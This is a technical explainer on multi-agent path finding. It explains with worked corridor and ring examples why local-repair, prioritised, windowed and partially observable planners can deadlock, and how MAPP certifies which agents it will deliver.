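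Agents in a distributed system may also not know the number of blanks on the whole map, which Kornhauser's test requires. Suppose A, at vertex 1, has to trade places with B but can see only D, which is next to A. The exchange is possible if vertex 4 is empty but not if E is there. A sees the same thing in both cases, so no rule based only on what A sees can determine whether it should keep trying.

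## Why do separately planned paths get stuck?

Faster decoupled planners get stuck for much the same reason as Push and Swap. Each fixes something early, such as a route or a planning order, and cannot undo it.

### Replanning at each collision

Silver describes Local Repair A* (LRA*) as the method video games commonly used in 2005. Each agent runs its own A* search to its goal and ignores all other agents except its immediate neighbours. It follows this route until another agent occupies its next vertex, then searches again from where it is.

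In the corridor with the pocket, A and B reach the same standstill as before, with A at 3 and B at 4. A searches again with vertex 4 closed and finds no route to 5. B searches with vertex 3 closed and finds no route to 1. A could let B pass by stepping into the pocket, but P is a dead end that lies on no route from 3 to 5, so A's search can never return it. LRA* is incomplete here because it only considers moves on an agent's own way to its goal, and the move that solves the problem only helps B.

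If there is another way round, the agents may keep moving forever without reaching their goals. On a ring of eight vertices numbered 0 to 7, suppose A is at 2 heading for 4 and B is at 3 heading for 0. Each blocks the other, so both turn round at the same time. Three moves later they meet again, with A at 7 and B at 6, and both turn round again. After three more moves they are back at 2 and 3. If only B had turned, A would have arrived in two moves and B in five.

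The usual fix is to add randomness. In Silver's version, an agent's "agitation level" rises each time it has to reroute, and the algorithm adds noise to its distance estimates in proportion to that level. Noise can change which of several routes a search prefers, but it does not help on the ring, where a blocked agent has one route left, or in the corridor, where it has none.

Silver tested LRA* on ten maze-like maps of 32 × 32 cells, with obstacles on a fifth of the cells. With 100 agents, about 20% failed to reach their goals within 100 turns. Agents crowded at the bottlenecks and milled about without getting through.

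### Planning in order of priority

Prioritised planning, which Erdmann and Lozano-Pérez proposed in 1987, resolves conflicts before the agents move. The agents plan one after another in a fixed order. Each takes a shortest path that avoids the paths of all the agents before it, including the vertices where those agents have parked. Silver's Cooperative A* (CA*) is a version that uses a reservation table, the same kind of shared table that WHCA* uses. As the survey *Where Paths Collide* (2025) explains, the planner never revises an earlier agent's path. If a later agent cannot find a way around it, the planner reports failure for that order.

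In the corridor, suppose A plans first. It walks straight to 5, and B has to find a path around that:

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Vertices B could have reached | 5 | 4 or 5 | 4 or 5 | 5 | none |

B has to pass through vertex 3 to get into the pocket, but the earliest it can arrive is step 2, when A is there. A then forces B back to the end of the corridor, where it has nowhere to go. The corridor is symmetric, so if B plans first, A gets trapped in the same way. Both orders fail, although the instance has a solution in which A waits one step at vertex 2 while B reaches the pocket. A's path doesn't include this wait because A planned as if B were not there.

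*Searching with Consistent Prioritization for Multi-Agent Path Finding* (Ma, Harabor and colleagues, 2018) shows that prioritised planning can only produce solutions in which no agent arrives later to accommodate a lower-priority agent. Some solvable instances have no such solution, so no priority order works for them.

*Prioritized Planning Algorithms for Trajectory Coordination of Multiple Mobile Robots* (Čáp, Novák and colleagues, 2014) gives a similar corridor example and distinguishes two ways an earlier agent can leave a later one without a path. It can run the later agent over, as A does to B above, or park in its way. The paper's revised algorithm, which keeps earlier agents off the starting positions of later ones, prevents the first failure on suitable layouts but does not solve the corridor example.

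An example from Ma and colleagues shows the second kind on the same corridor map. A again goes from 1 to 5, but B starts at 3 and only has to reach 2. If B plans first, it moves to 2 and stays there, permanently trapping A at vertex 1. If A plans first, both reach their goals, because B steps into the pocket, lets A pass, and then moves to 2.

Even when the agents plan in the right order, success may depend on how the search breaks ties. In another of their examples, with three agents, the first agent to plan has two shortest paths. One runs through the vertex where another agent is standing, and if the planner chooses it, the last agent can no longer reach its goal.

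A fixed priority order also applies to the whole journey, but the best solution may need agent A to go first at one crossing and agent B at the next. Ma and colleagues construct an instance of this kind in which the best solution has a sum of costs of 48, while no priority order achieves less than 49.

### What backtracking would cost

If one order fails, the planner can try another. But $M$ agents have $M!$ orders, which is 3.6 million for ten agents and about $2.4 \times 10^{18}$ for twenty. Trying them all at a millisecond each would take about an hour for ten agents and 77 million years for twenty.

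Ma and colleagues reduce this with Priority-Based Search (PBS), which orders two agents only once their paths collide. PBS begins with a shortest path for every agent. When two paths collide, it creates a branch for each choice of which agent has priority, then replans the lower-priority agent and any agents below it that this affects. It backtracks when a branch has no solution. With $M$ agents, a branch can order at most $M(M-1)/2$ pairs, or 45 for ten agents, and it usually needs far fewer. On a game map where agents vanish on arrival, PBS planned for 600 agents in 35 seconds after expanding 183 nodes on average.

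PBS is still incomplete because it searches only through priorities. In the corridor, it tries giving A priority over B and B priority over A, finds no path for the lower-priority agent in either branch, and reports "No Solution". CBS branches on the same collision but succeeds because it only bans an agent from one place at one moment. *An Analysis of Constraint-Based Multi-Agent Pathfinding Algorithms* attributes the difference to how long the constraints last, since a priority forces an agent to avoid another's entire path.

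To restore completeness, the planner would have to backtrack over paths as well. This takes little computation in the corridor. If A takes 5 steps instead of 4, it has four possible paths, depending on where it waits, and B has enough time if A waits at 1 or 2. On an open grid, though, a single agent has up to $5^{20}$ sequences of 20 moves, and combining these with the other agents' choices brings back the exponential growth of the joint search.

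Coordinating agents remains hard in general even when their routes are fixed and only the timing is left to search. *Coordination of Multiple Robots along Given Paths with Bounded Junction Complexity* (2023) proves that this problem is NP-hard even if no vertex lies on more than three paths. One variant is NP-hard even on a grid where every path is a straight line and no vertex lies on more than two paths. Push and Rotate avoids this hardness because it lets agents leave their planned routes.

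Some instances cannot be solved in any planning order because agents have to stay where they park. Combrink and colleagues discuss agents that have to complete a task at some location and could then move on. A standard prioritised planner leaves the first agent at its task location, where it may block the second, even though the first could step aside once it finished. They point out that changing the order does not fix this in general.

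### Planning a few steps at a time

Silver designed WHCA* to deal with parked agents and with sensitivity to the priority order. It reserves vertices only within a window of the next $w$ steps, and beyond that each agent assumes its path to the goal is clear. The agents replan at regular intervals, for example halfway through the window. They keep planning after they arrive, so a parked agent can move aside. The priority order also changes, so that every agent has top priority for a while.

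Replanning with alternating priority can solve the corridor. Suppose the window is two steps, and the agents replan after every step and take turns planning first. If an agent has several equally good plans, it picks the one that keeps it closer to its goal for longer. A and B advance to 2 and 4. Now B has priority and takes vertex 3, so A waits. Then A has priority and plans to move to vertex 3, so B's best move is to step into the pocket. The change of priority produces the one-step wait that a fixed order rules out, and both agents arrive within 6 steps.

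The same change of priority can also undo progress. In a ten-vertex corridor with the pocket still at vertex 3, suppose A is going from 1 to 10 and B from 10 to 1. They meet with A at 5 and B at 6, too far from the pocket for either to benefit from it when planning two steps ahead. A has priority and advances to 6, which forces B back to 7. Then B has priority and advances to 6, which forces A back to 5, and the cycle repeats forever.

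With a window of four or six steps and replanning at the halfway point, the agents still swing back and forth, only over a longer stretch. A window of eight is enough, because A then has time to back into the pocket and let B past before the priority changes. Silver recommends a window as long as the longest expected bottleneck, which the user has to predict. Agents may get stuck if the prediction is too low, and the planner does unnecessary work if it is too high.

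Windowed planners that do not use priorities have a related problem. *The Study of Highway for Lifelong Multi-Agent Path Finding* (Li and Sun, 2023) describes two agents that meet head-on and could pass by taking different sides of an obstacle. With a window of two steps, the quickest plan is for both to wait until the window ends and then walk straight through each other, since the planner ignores collisions after that point. The planner makes the same choice each time it replans, so neither agent ever moves. In this example a window of three steps is enough to make them go round, but a longer obstacle would need a longer window.

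### One-way streets

FAR tries to prevent such meetings by making the rows and columns of a grid one-way, with neighbouring rows and neighbouring columns running in opposite directions. Each agent plans its own route along them with A*. While the agents move, the algorithm looks for groups waiting for one another in a circle and tries to free them with local rules of thumb.

The directions rule out most head-on meetings but leave other deadlocks. For example, in a block of four cells, the upper row may run east, the right column south, the lower row west and the left column north. If an agent stands on each cell and wants to move to the next, all four wait in a circle. If agents may enter only empty cells, none can move until one steps off its route. A corridor one cell wide has to stay open in both directions, or agents could go through it only one way, so A and B still meet in the example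 corridor.

FAR is incomplete because it depends on a repair step that is not guaranteed to work. The step's rules of thumb may fail to break up a circle of agents, and the same agents may form another circle later. In Wang and Botea's tests on game maps, FAR and WHCA* each got only about four in five agents to their goals, fewer than the pair's later planner, MAPP.

### No measure of progress

A common way to prove that a procedure ends is to find a whole number that falls in every round and cannot drop below zero. In prioritised planning, this is the number of agents that still have no path. Čáp and colleagues note that prioritised planning succeeds or reports failure within $n$ rounds for $n$ agents.

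Each round can also be finite, but an agent must not be allowed to wait forever for a way to open. Ma and colleagues let the search keep track of time only until the last of the earlier agents has parked. The earlier agents stay still after that, so an ordinary search of the map can determine whether the agent can still get through.

Prioritised planning is incomplete, but its running time and the length of its solutions are both bounded. Once the earlier agents have parked, the next agent needs at most $|V|-1$ more steps if it can reach its goal, so the makespan is at most $n(|V|-1)$.

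LRA*, WHCA* and FAR have neither these bounds nor completeness. The sum of the agents' distances to their goals is an obvious measure of progress, but in the ten-vertex corridor it is the same in the livelock as on the way out of it. The sum is 10 when A is at 5 and B at 6, and it is still 10 after A has pushed B back a step. It also stays at 10 while A backs towards the pocket with B following, and falls only once B has got past. On the ring under LRA*, the sum is 5 each time the agents meet and rises to 7 in between.

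Without a quantity that is guaranteed to decrease, there is no limit on how many repairs the agents will need. Each step still takes modest computing time, but Wang and Botea note that LRA* may never terminate. Solution length is also unbounded because, although each detour is the shortest available when the agent takes it, other agents can force a new one any number of times. In Silver's tests with 100 agents, LRA* paths averaged more than twice the length of the shortest path on an empty map, while CA* paths were about 20% longer than the shortest path.

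Besides the usual time limit, Veerapaneni and colleagues therefore stopped a windowed planner once it had repeated earlier configurations 100 times.

### Why people use them anyway

These planners are fast, and on maps with enough room they usually succeed. With a window of 16, Silver's WHCA* took less than 0.1 seconds to start 100 agents moving and at most about 0.05 seconds per turn afterwards, on a desktop processor of the time. Fewer than 2% of the agents failed to arrive. The maps had about 820 free cells, so the agents filled roughly one in eight of them.

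Failure also matters less if the planner reports it quickly, as prioritised planning does, because there is time to try another order. Ma and colleagues compared several fixed orders on grids of 20 × 20 cells with random starts and goals. The fixed orders often failed. Giving priority to the agents with the shortest journeys worked worst, because those agents parked early and blocked the rest. Trying ten random orders solved every instance except some with more than 70 agents and obstacles on 10% of the cells.

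More recent work has not found a priority order that is best everywhere. *Pivot-and-Station Multi-Agent Path Finding* (2026) studies a variant of the problem in which agents travel to special vertices called pivots. Its prioritised planner solved 74–89% of instances and was far faster than a complete baseline. Prioritising the agents with the most potential collisions did best overall, but not on every measure.

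Signorile, Carli and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Continuous-Time MAPF and Industrial AGV Fleet Coordination with Lazy Priority-Based Search*, tested how far this holds in real warehouses by comparing planners on standard benchmark maps and on five layouts taken from real installations of automated guided vehicles (AGVs). On large, open benchmark maps with many vertices, prioritised planning with a fixed order was the best choice because it was the fastest and could handle hundreds of agents, while planners that revise priorities ran out of time. On small or cluttered maps, fixed-order planning broke down early.

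The warehouses were harder. With as many vehicles as each site actually uses, from 2 to 21, the fixed order failed on at least one of the 25 random instances on every layout, and on a layout with 21 vehicles it solved none. Most of the instances were solvable, because Signorile and colleagues' own planner, a faster version of PBS for continuous time, solved all of them on four layouts and about 80% on the fifth. One of those four layouts has only two vehicles, so a fixed order can fail even with two.

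Restarting with a new order, either random or with the failed agent moved to the front, closed much of the gap. These restarts matched the priority-revising planners on two layouts and missed at most two instances on two others, but were still far behind on the layout with 21 vehicles. The test may be harder than daily operation, because vehicles that arrive stay parked, whereas a working vehicle would soon leave for its next job.

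Windowed planners also do badly when space is tight. Veerapaneni and colleagues tested a windowed version of CBS on small, congested maps with only a few agents, using windows of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 steps. It failed on all of them with every window, while their own planner, which has a completeness guarantee, solved nearly all of the same instances. No single window was best on larger benchmark maps. Windows of 1 or 2 steps sometimes led to deadlock or livelock, and windows of 8 or 16 sometimes took too long to compute.

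## What is lost when each agent sees only its surroundings?

Agents with limited sight cannot always distinguish situations that call for different moves. In the crowded corridor, for example, A could not see whether vertex 4 was empty. Prioritised planning and WHCA* do not have this difficulty.

### Queues and rings

A ring of vertices has one side street at its north end and another at its south end. An agent stands on every vertex of the ring, and agents may enter only empty vertices. All of them want to go clockwise, except that the agent at the south end may want to turn into its side street. If it turns off, the others can then move up one after another. If it wants to stay on the ring, the agents are deadlocked, like the four on FAR's one-way cells, and the agent at the north or south end has to step into a side street to make room.

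The agent at the north end of a line of waiting agents only has to wait if the line is a queue, but may have to step aside if it is a deadlock. If the south end is beyond its sensing range, the agent sees the same thing in both cases. Wang and Rubenstein (2020) point out in *Walk, Stop, Count, and Swap* that a ring of waiting agents can be arbitrarily long, so no fixed sensing range is enough to recognise every ring.

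A deterministic rule without memory or messages depends only on the current view, so the north agent makes the same move in both cases. If the rule is to wait whenever the next vertex is full, no agent moves in the deadlock, so the views never change and the agents stay stuck. If the rule is to step aside, the north agent also leaves the queue, where it only had to wait. This wastes time but does not necessarily stop the agents from reaching their goals, although repeated detours can turn into a livelock. A rule of this kind must therefore sometimes deadlock or sometimes give way unnecessarily, but this does not prove that every such rule is incomplete.

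The ambiguity remains even if full rings are allowed to rotate. The deadlocked agents could then all step forward at once, but each would have to rely on the agent ahead to leave. An agent can have the same view in a queue whose front agent has parked for good. If it stepped forward there too, the first agent too far back to see the parked one would run into the agent ahead of it.

### A corridor where no rule works

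*On Computing Universal Plans for Partially Observable Multi-Agent Path Finding* (Zhu and Lin, 2023) studies agents that know the map and their own goal but see other agents only within a fixed range. The agents have no memory, send no messages, and stay at their goal once they reach it. Each agent follows its own rule, computed in advance, and the rules have to succeed from every starting configuration.

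Suppose that A, whose goal is 5, and B, whose goal is 1, see only the vertices next to their own. Then no pair of rules works:

1. If B has parked at 1 and A is in the pocket, A sees nobody. If it stayed in the pocket now, it would stay forever, so its rule must be to step out to vertex 3 whenever it sees nobody from there. The same holds for B.
2. If A is at 2 and B is in the pocket, neither sees the other, and B is about to step out to 3. A must therefore not enter 3 when it sees nobody from vertex 2, or the two would collide. Likewise, B must not enter 3 when it sees nobody from vertex 4.
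3. Now start A at 2 and B at 4. Neither sees the other, so neither enters 3. A can only move between 1 and 2, and B between 4 and 5, so they never see each other and never arrive.

A central planner can solve the instance from all 30 configurations. Suitable rules also exist if the agents see two vertices away, because A and B can then see each other before they compete for vertex 3, and B can always give way. If the agents see only one vertex away, rules still exist provided they always start at 1 and 5. A waits at 2 until it sees B at 3, and they then follow the earlier solution in which B steps aside.

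Zhu and Lin found the same pattern by computer. Their program searches all possible rules for a given map and set of goals, so if it finds none, none exists. They left out goals that block one another, such as one that parks an agent in the only doorway. When agents had a range of one cell, working rules existed for 378 of the remaining 437 sets of goals on 4 × 4 maps with three agents, and for 1,713 of 1,801 on 5 × 5 maps with two agents. With a range of two cells, rules existed in every case.

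Zhu and Lin conjecture that if a range of two cells is not enough, a longer range will not be enough either. Their evidence does not cover the ring above, since a full ring on a grid requires at least four agents. Testing larger groups is slow, since five agents on a 3 × 3 map took more than eight hours.

These rules also contain information that the agents can't see, because the computer tailors them to the map and to everyone's goals. Zhu and Lin also looked for a common traffic rule that depends only on where an agent sees others relative to itself. On an empty 6 × 6 map with two agents, no such rule worked for any of the 1,260 pairs of goals, even when the sensors covered the whole map. When the rule could also depend on the agent's own location, a working rule existed for every pair. Zhu and Lin suggest that agents near the edge of the map have to behave differently from those in the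 middle.

### What memory, messages and chance change

A longer range does not help if nothing distinguishes the agents. Suppose that A and B move simultaneously and follow the same deterministic rule, which refers only to distances, not to the names of agents or vertices. The left half of the corridor mirrors the right half, so if A starts at 1 and B at 5, B is always at the mirror image of A's vertex. Vertex 3 and the pocket are their own mirror images, so neither agent can enter them without colliding with the other, and the two never pass. More memory does not help either. To pass, the agents need something that differs between them, such as serial numbers, turns to move, or coin tosses.

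Nebel, Bolander and colleagues (2019), in *Implicitly Coordinated Multi-Agent Path Finding under Destination Uncertainty*, study agents that see everything but send no messages. Each agent plans moves for the whole group. Agents act one at a time, and an agent can act only if its plan starts with its own move. The others replan if they did not expect that move. If every agent plans for another to go first, they all wait forever. Agents can avoid this by planning to move first whenever possible, but they may then keep undoing one another's moves.

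Nebel and colleagues prove that such agents succeed on every solvable instance if they also consider only shortest plans, because whichever agent moves, the shortest remaining plan gets one step shorter. The agents need no memory, but they may have to solve an NP-hard problem after every move.

Agents with memory can avoid the NP-hard problem by remembering all the moves so far and never planning to return to an earlier configuration. They also always succeed on solvable instances, but may take exponentially many moves. In one example, every agent starts one step from its goal. Ten agents need only ten moves, but could pass through about a thousand configurations before they all arrive.

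If the agents do not know one another's destinations, choosing only shortest plans no longer guarantees success, and they can keep moving forever. Remembering past moves still guarantees success if there is a plan that works for every possible combination of destinations and that any of the agents could carry out.

Memory is less useful to an agent that sees only part of a ring. The agent can notice that it has waited a long time, but a queue may also stand still that long if its front is blocked. Memory does help with agents that have just moved out of sight. DeWeese and Qu (2025), in *Thinking Beyond Visibility*, report that agents with short sight often get stuck in simulations because they forget each other, and that remembering unseen agents can resolve this. Messages can carry information all the way round a ring, and Wang and Rubenstein's agents use them to distinguish a ring from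 a queue.

Random moves make it unnecessary to distinguish a ring from a queue. If every agent that could step aside does so with some small probability, one of them eventually frees the ring, though agents in queues also make some pointless detours. As with the random moves in the corridor, the guarantee is at best probabilistic.

### Is there a general impossibility theorem?

No published theorem seems to settle which path planning instances agents with limited sight and no messages cannot solve. The corridor proof covers one small map, and Zhu and Lin leave a general characterisation to future work. Grover, Liu and Sycara (2022), in *The Before, During and After of Multi-Robot Deadlock*, credit Duhaut and co-authors with showing in 2007 that robots cannot avoid deadlock without sharing information about the global situation, but do not say for which maps, sensing ranges or rules this holds.

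A vertex holds one agent at a time, much as a lock shared by computer processes can be held by only one of them. *Distributed controller synthesis for deadlock avoidance* (Gimbert, Mascle and colleagues, 2025) proves that it is undecidable whether local controllers can keep processes that share locks free of deadlock, even for three processes with a fixed number of locks each. This means that no algorithm answers the question correctly in every case. For rules without memory on a finite map, however, the question is decidable because there are only finitely many rules, and Zhu and Lin's program tries them all.

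### Why hardness is not incompleteness

People sometimes cite a different theorem to explain why distributed planners are incomplete. It concerns the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP), a general model in which several agents act on partial observations to maximise a shared reward, and their actions may have random effects. Path planning fits this model, and *SRMT* (2025) uses it for agents that know the whole map but see other agents only in a square window around themselves. *Advancing Learnable Multi-Agent Pathfinding Solvers with Active Fine-Tuning* (2025) trains a single policy that every agent applies to its own local view.

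*The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2013) shows that finding the best policies for a limited number of steps is NEXP-complete, so no polynomial-time algorithm can solve the problem in general. Without a limit on the number of steps, the problem is undecidable.

The theorem does not rule out complete distributed planners. It concerns finding the best policy, and finding any policy that works can be much easier, as it is for a central planner on an undirected graph. It also limits only how fast a planner can be, and a slow planner can still solve every solvable instance, as CBS does.

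The theorem also covers every problem that fits the model, not only path planning. DeWeese and Qu study problems in which agents affect one another only at close range and move a limited distance per step. For these problems, they give policies whose loss in reward, compared with agents that see everything, shrinks exponentially as the range of sight grows. But a policy with a small loss is not necessarily complete. In DeWeese and Qu's simulations, some policies that meet the same kind of bound got stuck when sight was short.

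The agents in the corridor fail for a different reason. No pair of rules works when each agent sees only one vertex away, so even unlimited computing power would not help.

### Symmetry in open space

In open space agents have room to pass, but symmetry can still stop them. Grover and colleagues analyse agents that move freely in the plane and choose their velocities continuously. Agent $i$, at position $p_i$ with goal $g_i$, would like to move straight to its goal at the velocity $\hat u_i = -k_i(p_i - g_i)$, where the gain $k_i$ sets how fast it goes. A safety filter, based on what control theorists call a control barrier function, replaces this with the nearest velocity $u_i$ that satisfies, for every other agent $j$,

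$$-(p_i-p_j)^{T}u_i \;\le\; \frac{\gamma}{4}\left(\|p_i-p_j\|^2-D_s^2\right).$$

The left side is large when $i$ is heading quickly towards $j$. The right side falls to zero as the distance between them approaches the safety margin $D_s$, so the agents slow down as they get closer. The constant $\gamma$ sets how late they brake.

Place two agents on a line with their goals, so that each has to get past the other. Grover and colleagues prove that they always deadlock, whatever their gains. Each agent's preferred velocity points along the line, and so does the filter's correction, because it acts along the line between the two agents. Neither ever gets a sideways velocity, and they can't pass without one. Once both are braking, the distance $D$ between them obeys

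$$D(t)^2 - D_s^2 = \left(D_0^2 - D_s^2\right)e^{-\gamma t},$$

where $D_0$ is the distance when the second agent starts to brake. The gains do not appear in this formula. An agent with a higher gain may start braking earlier, but both still come to rest at the safety margin. Grover and colleagues also prove deadlock for three agents on the corners of an equilateral triangle whose goals lie straight across the centre. That proof assumes equal gains, so only the two-agent result shows that different settings do not help.

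In a deadlock of this kind, each agent's pull towards its goal balances the push from other agents at the safety margin. Grover, Liu and Sycara (2019), in *Deadlock Analysis and Resolution for Multi-Robot Systems (Extended Version)*, found the same balance for agents with limited acceleration.

For two agents, the set of deadlock positions has measure zero, so a position picked at random is almost never one, but this does not determine how many starting positions lead to deadlock. In experiments with two wheeled robots, deadlock occurred only if the robots were perfectly aligned at the start. Sensor noise made this hard to arrange, so Grover and colleagues started them in deadlock. Three real robots, however, deadlocked without being placed in that state.

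A small random push gets the agents moving, but the controller that caused the deadlock then takes over again and may cause another. The push can also violate the safety margin. The exit controller of Grover and colleagues therefore works in three phases:

1. The agents use the safety filter until they have almost stopped short of their goals.
2. They rotate around their common centre, keeping exactly the safety distance, until they have swapped places.
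3. They switch off the filter and head straight for their goals. The distance between them no longer shrinks, so they stay safe.

Grover and colleagues prove that two agents then reach their goals without falling back into deadlock. They describe three agents as a simple extension, but the controller for that case handles only the triangular deadlock. The agents have to rotate in the same direction, and this shared convention breaks the symmetry. They also need free space around them, so the method would not work in a corridor one agent wide.

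The standard reactive method for mobile robots, Optimal Reciprocal Collision Avoidance (ORCA), has similar trouble. Each agent computes which velocities avoid collisions and picks one, expecting the others to react in the same way (hence "reciprocal"). There is no central planner, and the agents do not search for a route around one another. Chen and Chandra (2025) note in *LIVEPOINT* that agents in tight spaces can adjust their velocities so much to avoid collisions that they stall.

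Chen and Chandra's own controller checks for symmetry before a deadlock forms. It measures the angle between the line from one agent to another and their relative velocity, and changes their speeds slightly if the angle is close to zero. In simulated doorways and intersections, the agents always arrived, while ORCA failed. Changing speed works there because one agent can go through first, but it would not be enough for A and B in the corridor, where one of them has to leave its route.

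### When areas do the planning

Local knowledge also leads to a loss of completeness when each area of the map is planned separately. In *Spatially Distributed Multiagent Path Planning* (Wilt and Botea, 2014), each area has a controller, a program that routes the agents inside it and cannot see into other areas. Controllers of neighbouring areas exchange messages to hand agents over at the border.

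Wilt and Botea prove that this arrangement can be complete. The controllers take turns, and each may move agents within its area, hand one over or pass. They have to try every option and be able to undo earlier choices. They also have to detect when the whole map returns to an earlier configuration, although each sees only its own area. Each controller therefore lists the earlier times at which its area looked as it does now. If one of two controllers lists times 3 and 7 and the other lists 7 and 9, the whole map is in the same configuration as at time 7. With enough messages, the controllers can search as thoroughly as a central planner, but they face the same exponential number of configurations.

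SDP, the program that Wilt and Botea implemented, gives up completeness for speed. It considers only one sequence of areas for each agent, so an agent cannot try another route if that one is blocked. SDP can also fail at narrow passages, because a passage's controller cannot see the next area. Before accepting an agent, the controller simulates its own traffic and assumes that agents reaching the exit can leave at once. If the next area is full, the passage may have no room for an agent that the controller has already accepted, in which case SDP halts without a solution.

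Wilt and Botea tested SDP on 27 maps from the game *Dragon Age: Origins*. On nine of them, SDP had a much shorter makespan than MAPP and a parallel version of Push and Swap once the maps became crowded. But they stopped adding agents to a map once SDP failed to finish all ten runs, so the comparison leaves out the more crowded instances on which SDP halted.

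## Can a planner prove beforehand which agents it will deliver?

MAPP (multi-agent path planning) checks an instance before planning and lists the agents it is sure to deliver. With SDP, users learn of a failure only when the planner halts, and with FAR or WHCA* they may never learn of it. *Tractable Multi-Agent Path Planning on Grid Maps* (Wang and Botea, 2009) presented the basic MAPP algorithm with proofs but no experiments. Wang and Botea extended it in 2011 and tested it on large game maps.

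MAPP computes a path for each agent separately and never searches for a new one. When two agents meet, the one with higher priority pushes the other aside, and the other returns to its path later. This works only if there is always somewhere to push an agent, so MAPP looks for paths that meet this condition.

### The SLIDABLE class

Write an agent's path as $l_0, l_1, \dots, l_k$, where $l_0$ is its start and $l_k$ its goal. MAPP certifies the agent if it finds a path that meets three conditions:

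1. Alternate connectivity: for every three consecutive vertices $l_{i-1}, l_i, l_{i+1}$ on the path, except the last three, a detour leads from $l_{i-1}$ to $l_{i+1}$ without going through $l_i$.
2. Initial blank: $l_1$ is empty at the start.
3. Target isolation: the agent's goal lies on no other agent's path and on no detour.

Wang and Botea call such an agent SLIDABLE. An instance belongs to the class SLIDABLE if all its agents do.

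The detour lets an agent clear the vertex ahead, because other agents can move along it from $l_{i+1}$ towards $l_{i-1}$, the vertex that the agent has just left, much as tiles slide towards the gap in the 15-puzzle. An agent at its start has not left any vertex yet, so it needs the vertex in front to be empty. Target isolation ensures that an agent never has to move again once it has arrived. It also keeps other agents off the goal, so the agent never has to clear it, which is why the last three vertices are an exception.

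Under target isolation, no agent may start on another's goal, because a path includes its starting vertex. Two agents that must swap places therefore never satisfy this condition, even in an open hall. The corridor with the pocket fails for this reason and also because it lacks detours.

Alternate connectivity also rules out most journeys through a doorway one vertex wide. If the doorway is the only link between two rooms, there is no detour around it, so an agent can pass through only if its goal is the very next vertex. BIBOX has a similar requirement for the whole map, while MAPP needs detours only around the vertices its agents travel through.

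To find a suitable path, MAPP runs A* with one change. After moving from $x$ to a neighbour $x'$, the search may continue to $x''$ only if a detour connects $x$ to $x''$ without passing through $x'$. This condition depends on the previous vertex $x$, so on a grid the search may have to expand the same vertex up to three times.

The detours depend on the map and the goals but not on the agent, so MAPP computes each one once and stores it. A grid with $m$ vertices needs at most $6m$ detours, because there are at most 12 ways to make two moves from a vertex without turning straight back, and each detour serves both directions. For the largest map in the 2011 tests, which has 51,586 vertices, the limit is about 310,000. The whole check takes polynomial time, and when it succeeds, MAPP has no searching left to do and only has to decide which agents move at each step.

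### Two agents, move by move

A grid has two rows, with vertices 1 to 5 in the upper row and 6 to 10 below them in the same order. An extra vertex, X, is connected only to vertex 4, and another, Y, only to vertex 2. Agent A follows the path 1-2-3-4-X, and agent B follows 5-4-3-2-Y.

Both agents qualify. A has the detours 1-6-7-8-3 around vertex 2 and 2-7-8-9-4 around vertex 3. B has the detours 5-10-9-8-3 around vertex 4 and 4-9-8-7-2 around vertex 3. The vertices in front of the agents are empty, and neither X nor Y lies on a detour or on the other agent's path.

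MAPP now ranks the agents, and they take turns in that order, again and again. An agent between its start and its goal has a private zone, which consists of its own vertex and the one behind it on its path. At its start, at its goal or off its path, the zone is only the vertex where it stands. On its turn, an agent acts as follows:

- It does nothing if a higher-ranked agent has pushed it off its path, if the next vertex is in a higher-ranked agent's private zone, or if it has already visited the next vertex during this stage.
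- Otherwise, if the next vertex is empty, it moves there.
- If a lower-ranked agent is in the way, MAPP finds the blank on the detour that is nearest to the next vertex. Every agent between the two shifts one place towards the blank, and the agent then moves forward. It does nothing if this would disturb a higher-ranked agent's private zone.

Wang and Botea call the shifting "blank travel" and the whole stage a progression step. It ends when no agent can move any more. With A ranked above B, the example runs like this:

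| Stage | A | B | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 5 | |
| Progression | 2 | 4 | Both move into empty vertices |
| | 3 | 4 | Vertex 3 is in A's private zone, so B waits |
| | 4 | 9 | B slides from 4 to 9, and A takes vertex 4 |
| | X | 9 | A arrives; B is off its path and does nothing |
| Repositioning | X | 4 | B undoes its last move |
| Progression | X | 3 | B moves along its path |
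| | X | 2 | |
| | X | Y | B arrives |

B could slide to 9 immediately because that vertex was empty. If three more agents had stood on 7, 8 and 9, the nearest empty vertex would have been 2, which A had just left. The agent on 7 would then have moved to 2, the agents on 8 and 9 would have followed to 7 and 8, and B would also have ended up on 9.

In the repositioning step, MAPP prepares the remaining agents for the next progression step by undoing their moves in reverse order until each one is on its path with an empty vertex in front. Here it needs to undo only one move. The agents make 10 moves in total, but 8 would be enough if B waited at 5 until A had turned off to X.

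### Why every certified agent arrives

The proof follows the highest-ranked agent in each progression step, which Wang and Botea call the master, and shows that it moves forward on every turn. The master acts first and begins with an empty vertex in front of it, so it takes that vertex. From then on, the vertex behind it belongs to its private zone, which no lower-ranked agent can enter, so the detour around the master always contains at least one blank. No higher-ranked agent's private zone can stop the blank from travelling, and no delivered agent stands on the detour, because goals never lie on detours. Other agents can't push the master off its path either, so it reaches its goal after at most as many turns as its path has edges.

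The other agents cannot keep the progression step going forever, because no configuration repeats within it. Suppose one did, and let A be the highest-ranked agent that moved between the two occurrences. An agent that pushes others always moves forward itself, and no agent ranked above A moved, so none of them can have pushed A. A therefore only moved forward along its own path, which never visits a vertex twice, so it cannot be back where it was. Since a map has finitely many configurations, the progression step ends.

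Repositioning always succeeds too. At worst, the remaining agents undo all their moves since the progression step began, which leaves each with an empty vertex in front again. The agents that have arrived since then do not block this return, because no path or detour crosses their goals.

Each round thus delivers at least the master, so $n$ agents need at most $n$ rounds. The order of the agents does not matter for the proof and may change between rounds. Wang and Botea suggest putting agents close to their goals first, so that they are soon out of the way.

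If some agents fail the check, the proof still applies to the rest, the certified agents, which form a smaller SLIDABLE instance. That instance leaves out the agents that failed, but a real robot that failed the check would still take up space, perhaps on a certified robot's goal. MAPP can also try to deliver all the agents, ranking the uncertified ones lowest so that certified agents can push them aside, but the proofs assume that it attempts only the certified ones.

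### Bounds on moves and time

The bounds come from counting moves. Let $n$ be the number of agents, $m$ the number of vertices and $\lambda$ the length of the longest detour. In one progression step an agent never covers the same part of its path twice, so it moves forward at most $m$ times. Each of these moves shifts at most about $\lambda$ other agents. A progression step therefore takes on the order of $nm\lambda$ moves at most, and repositioning takes no more than that. With at most $n$ rounds, the total is

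$$O(n \cdot nm\lambda) = O(n^2 m \lambda).$$

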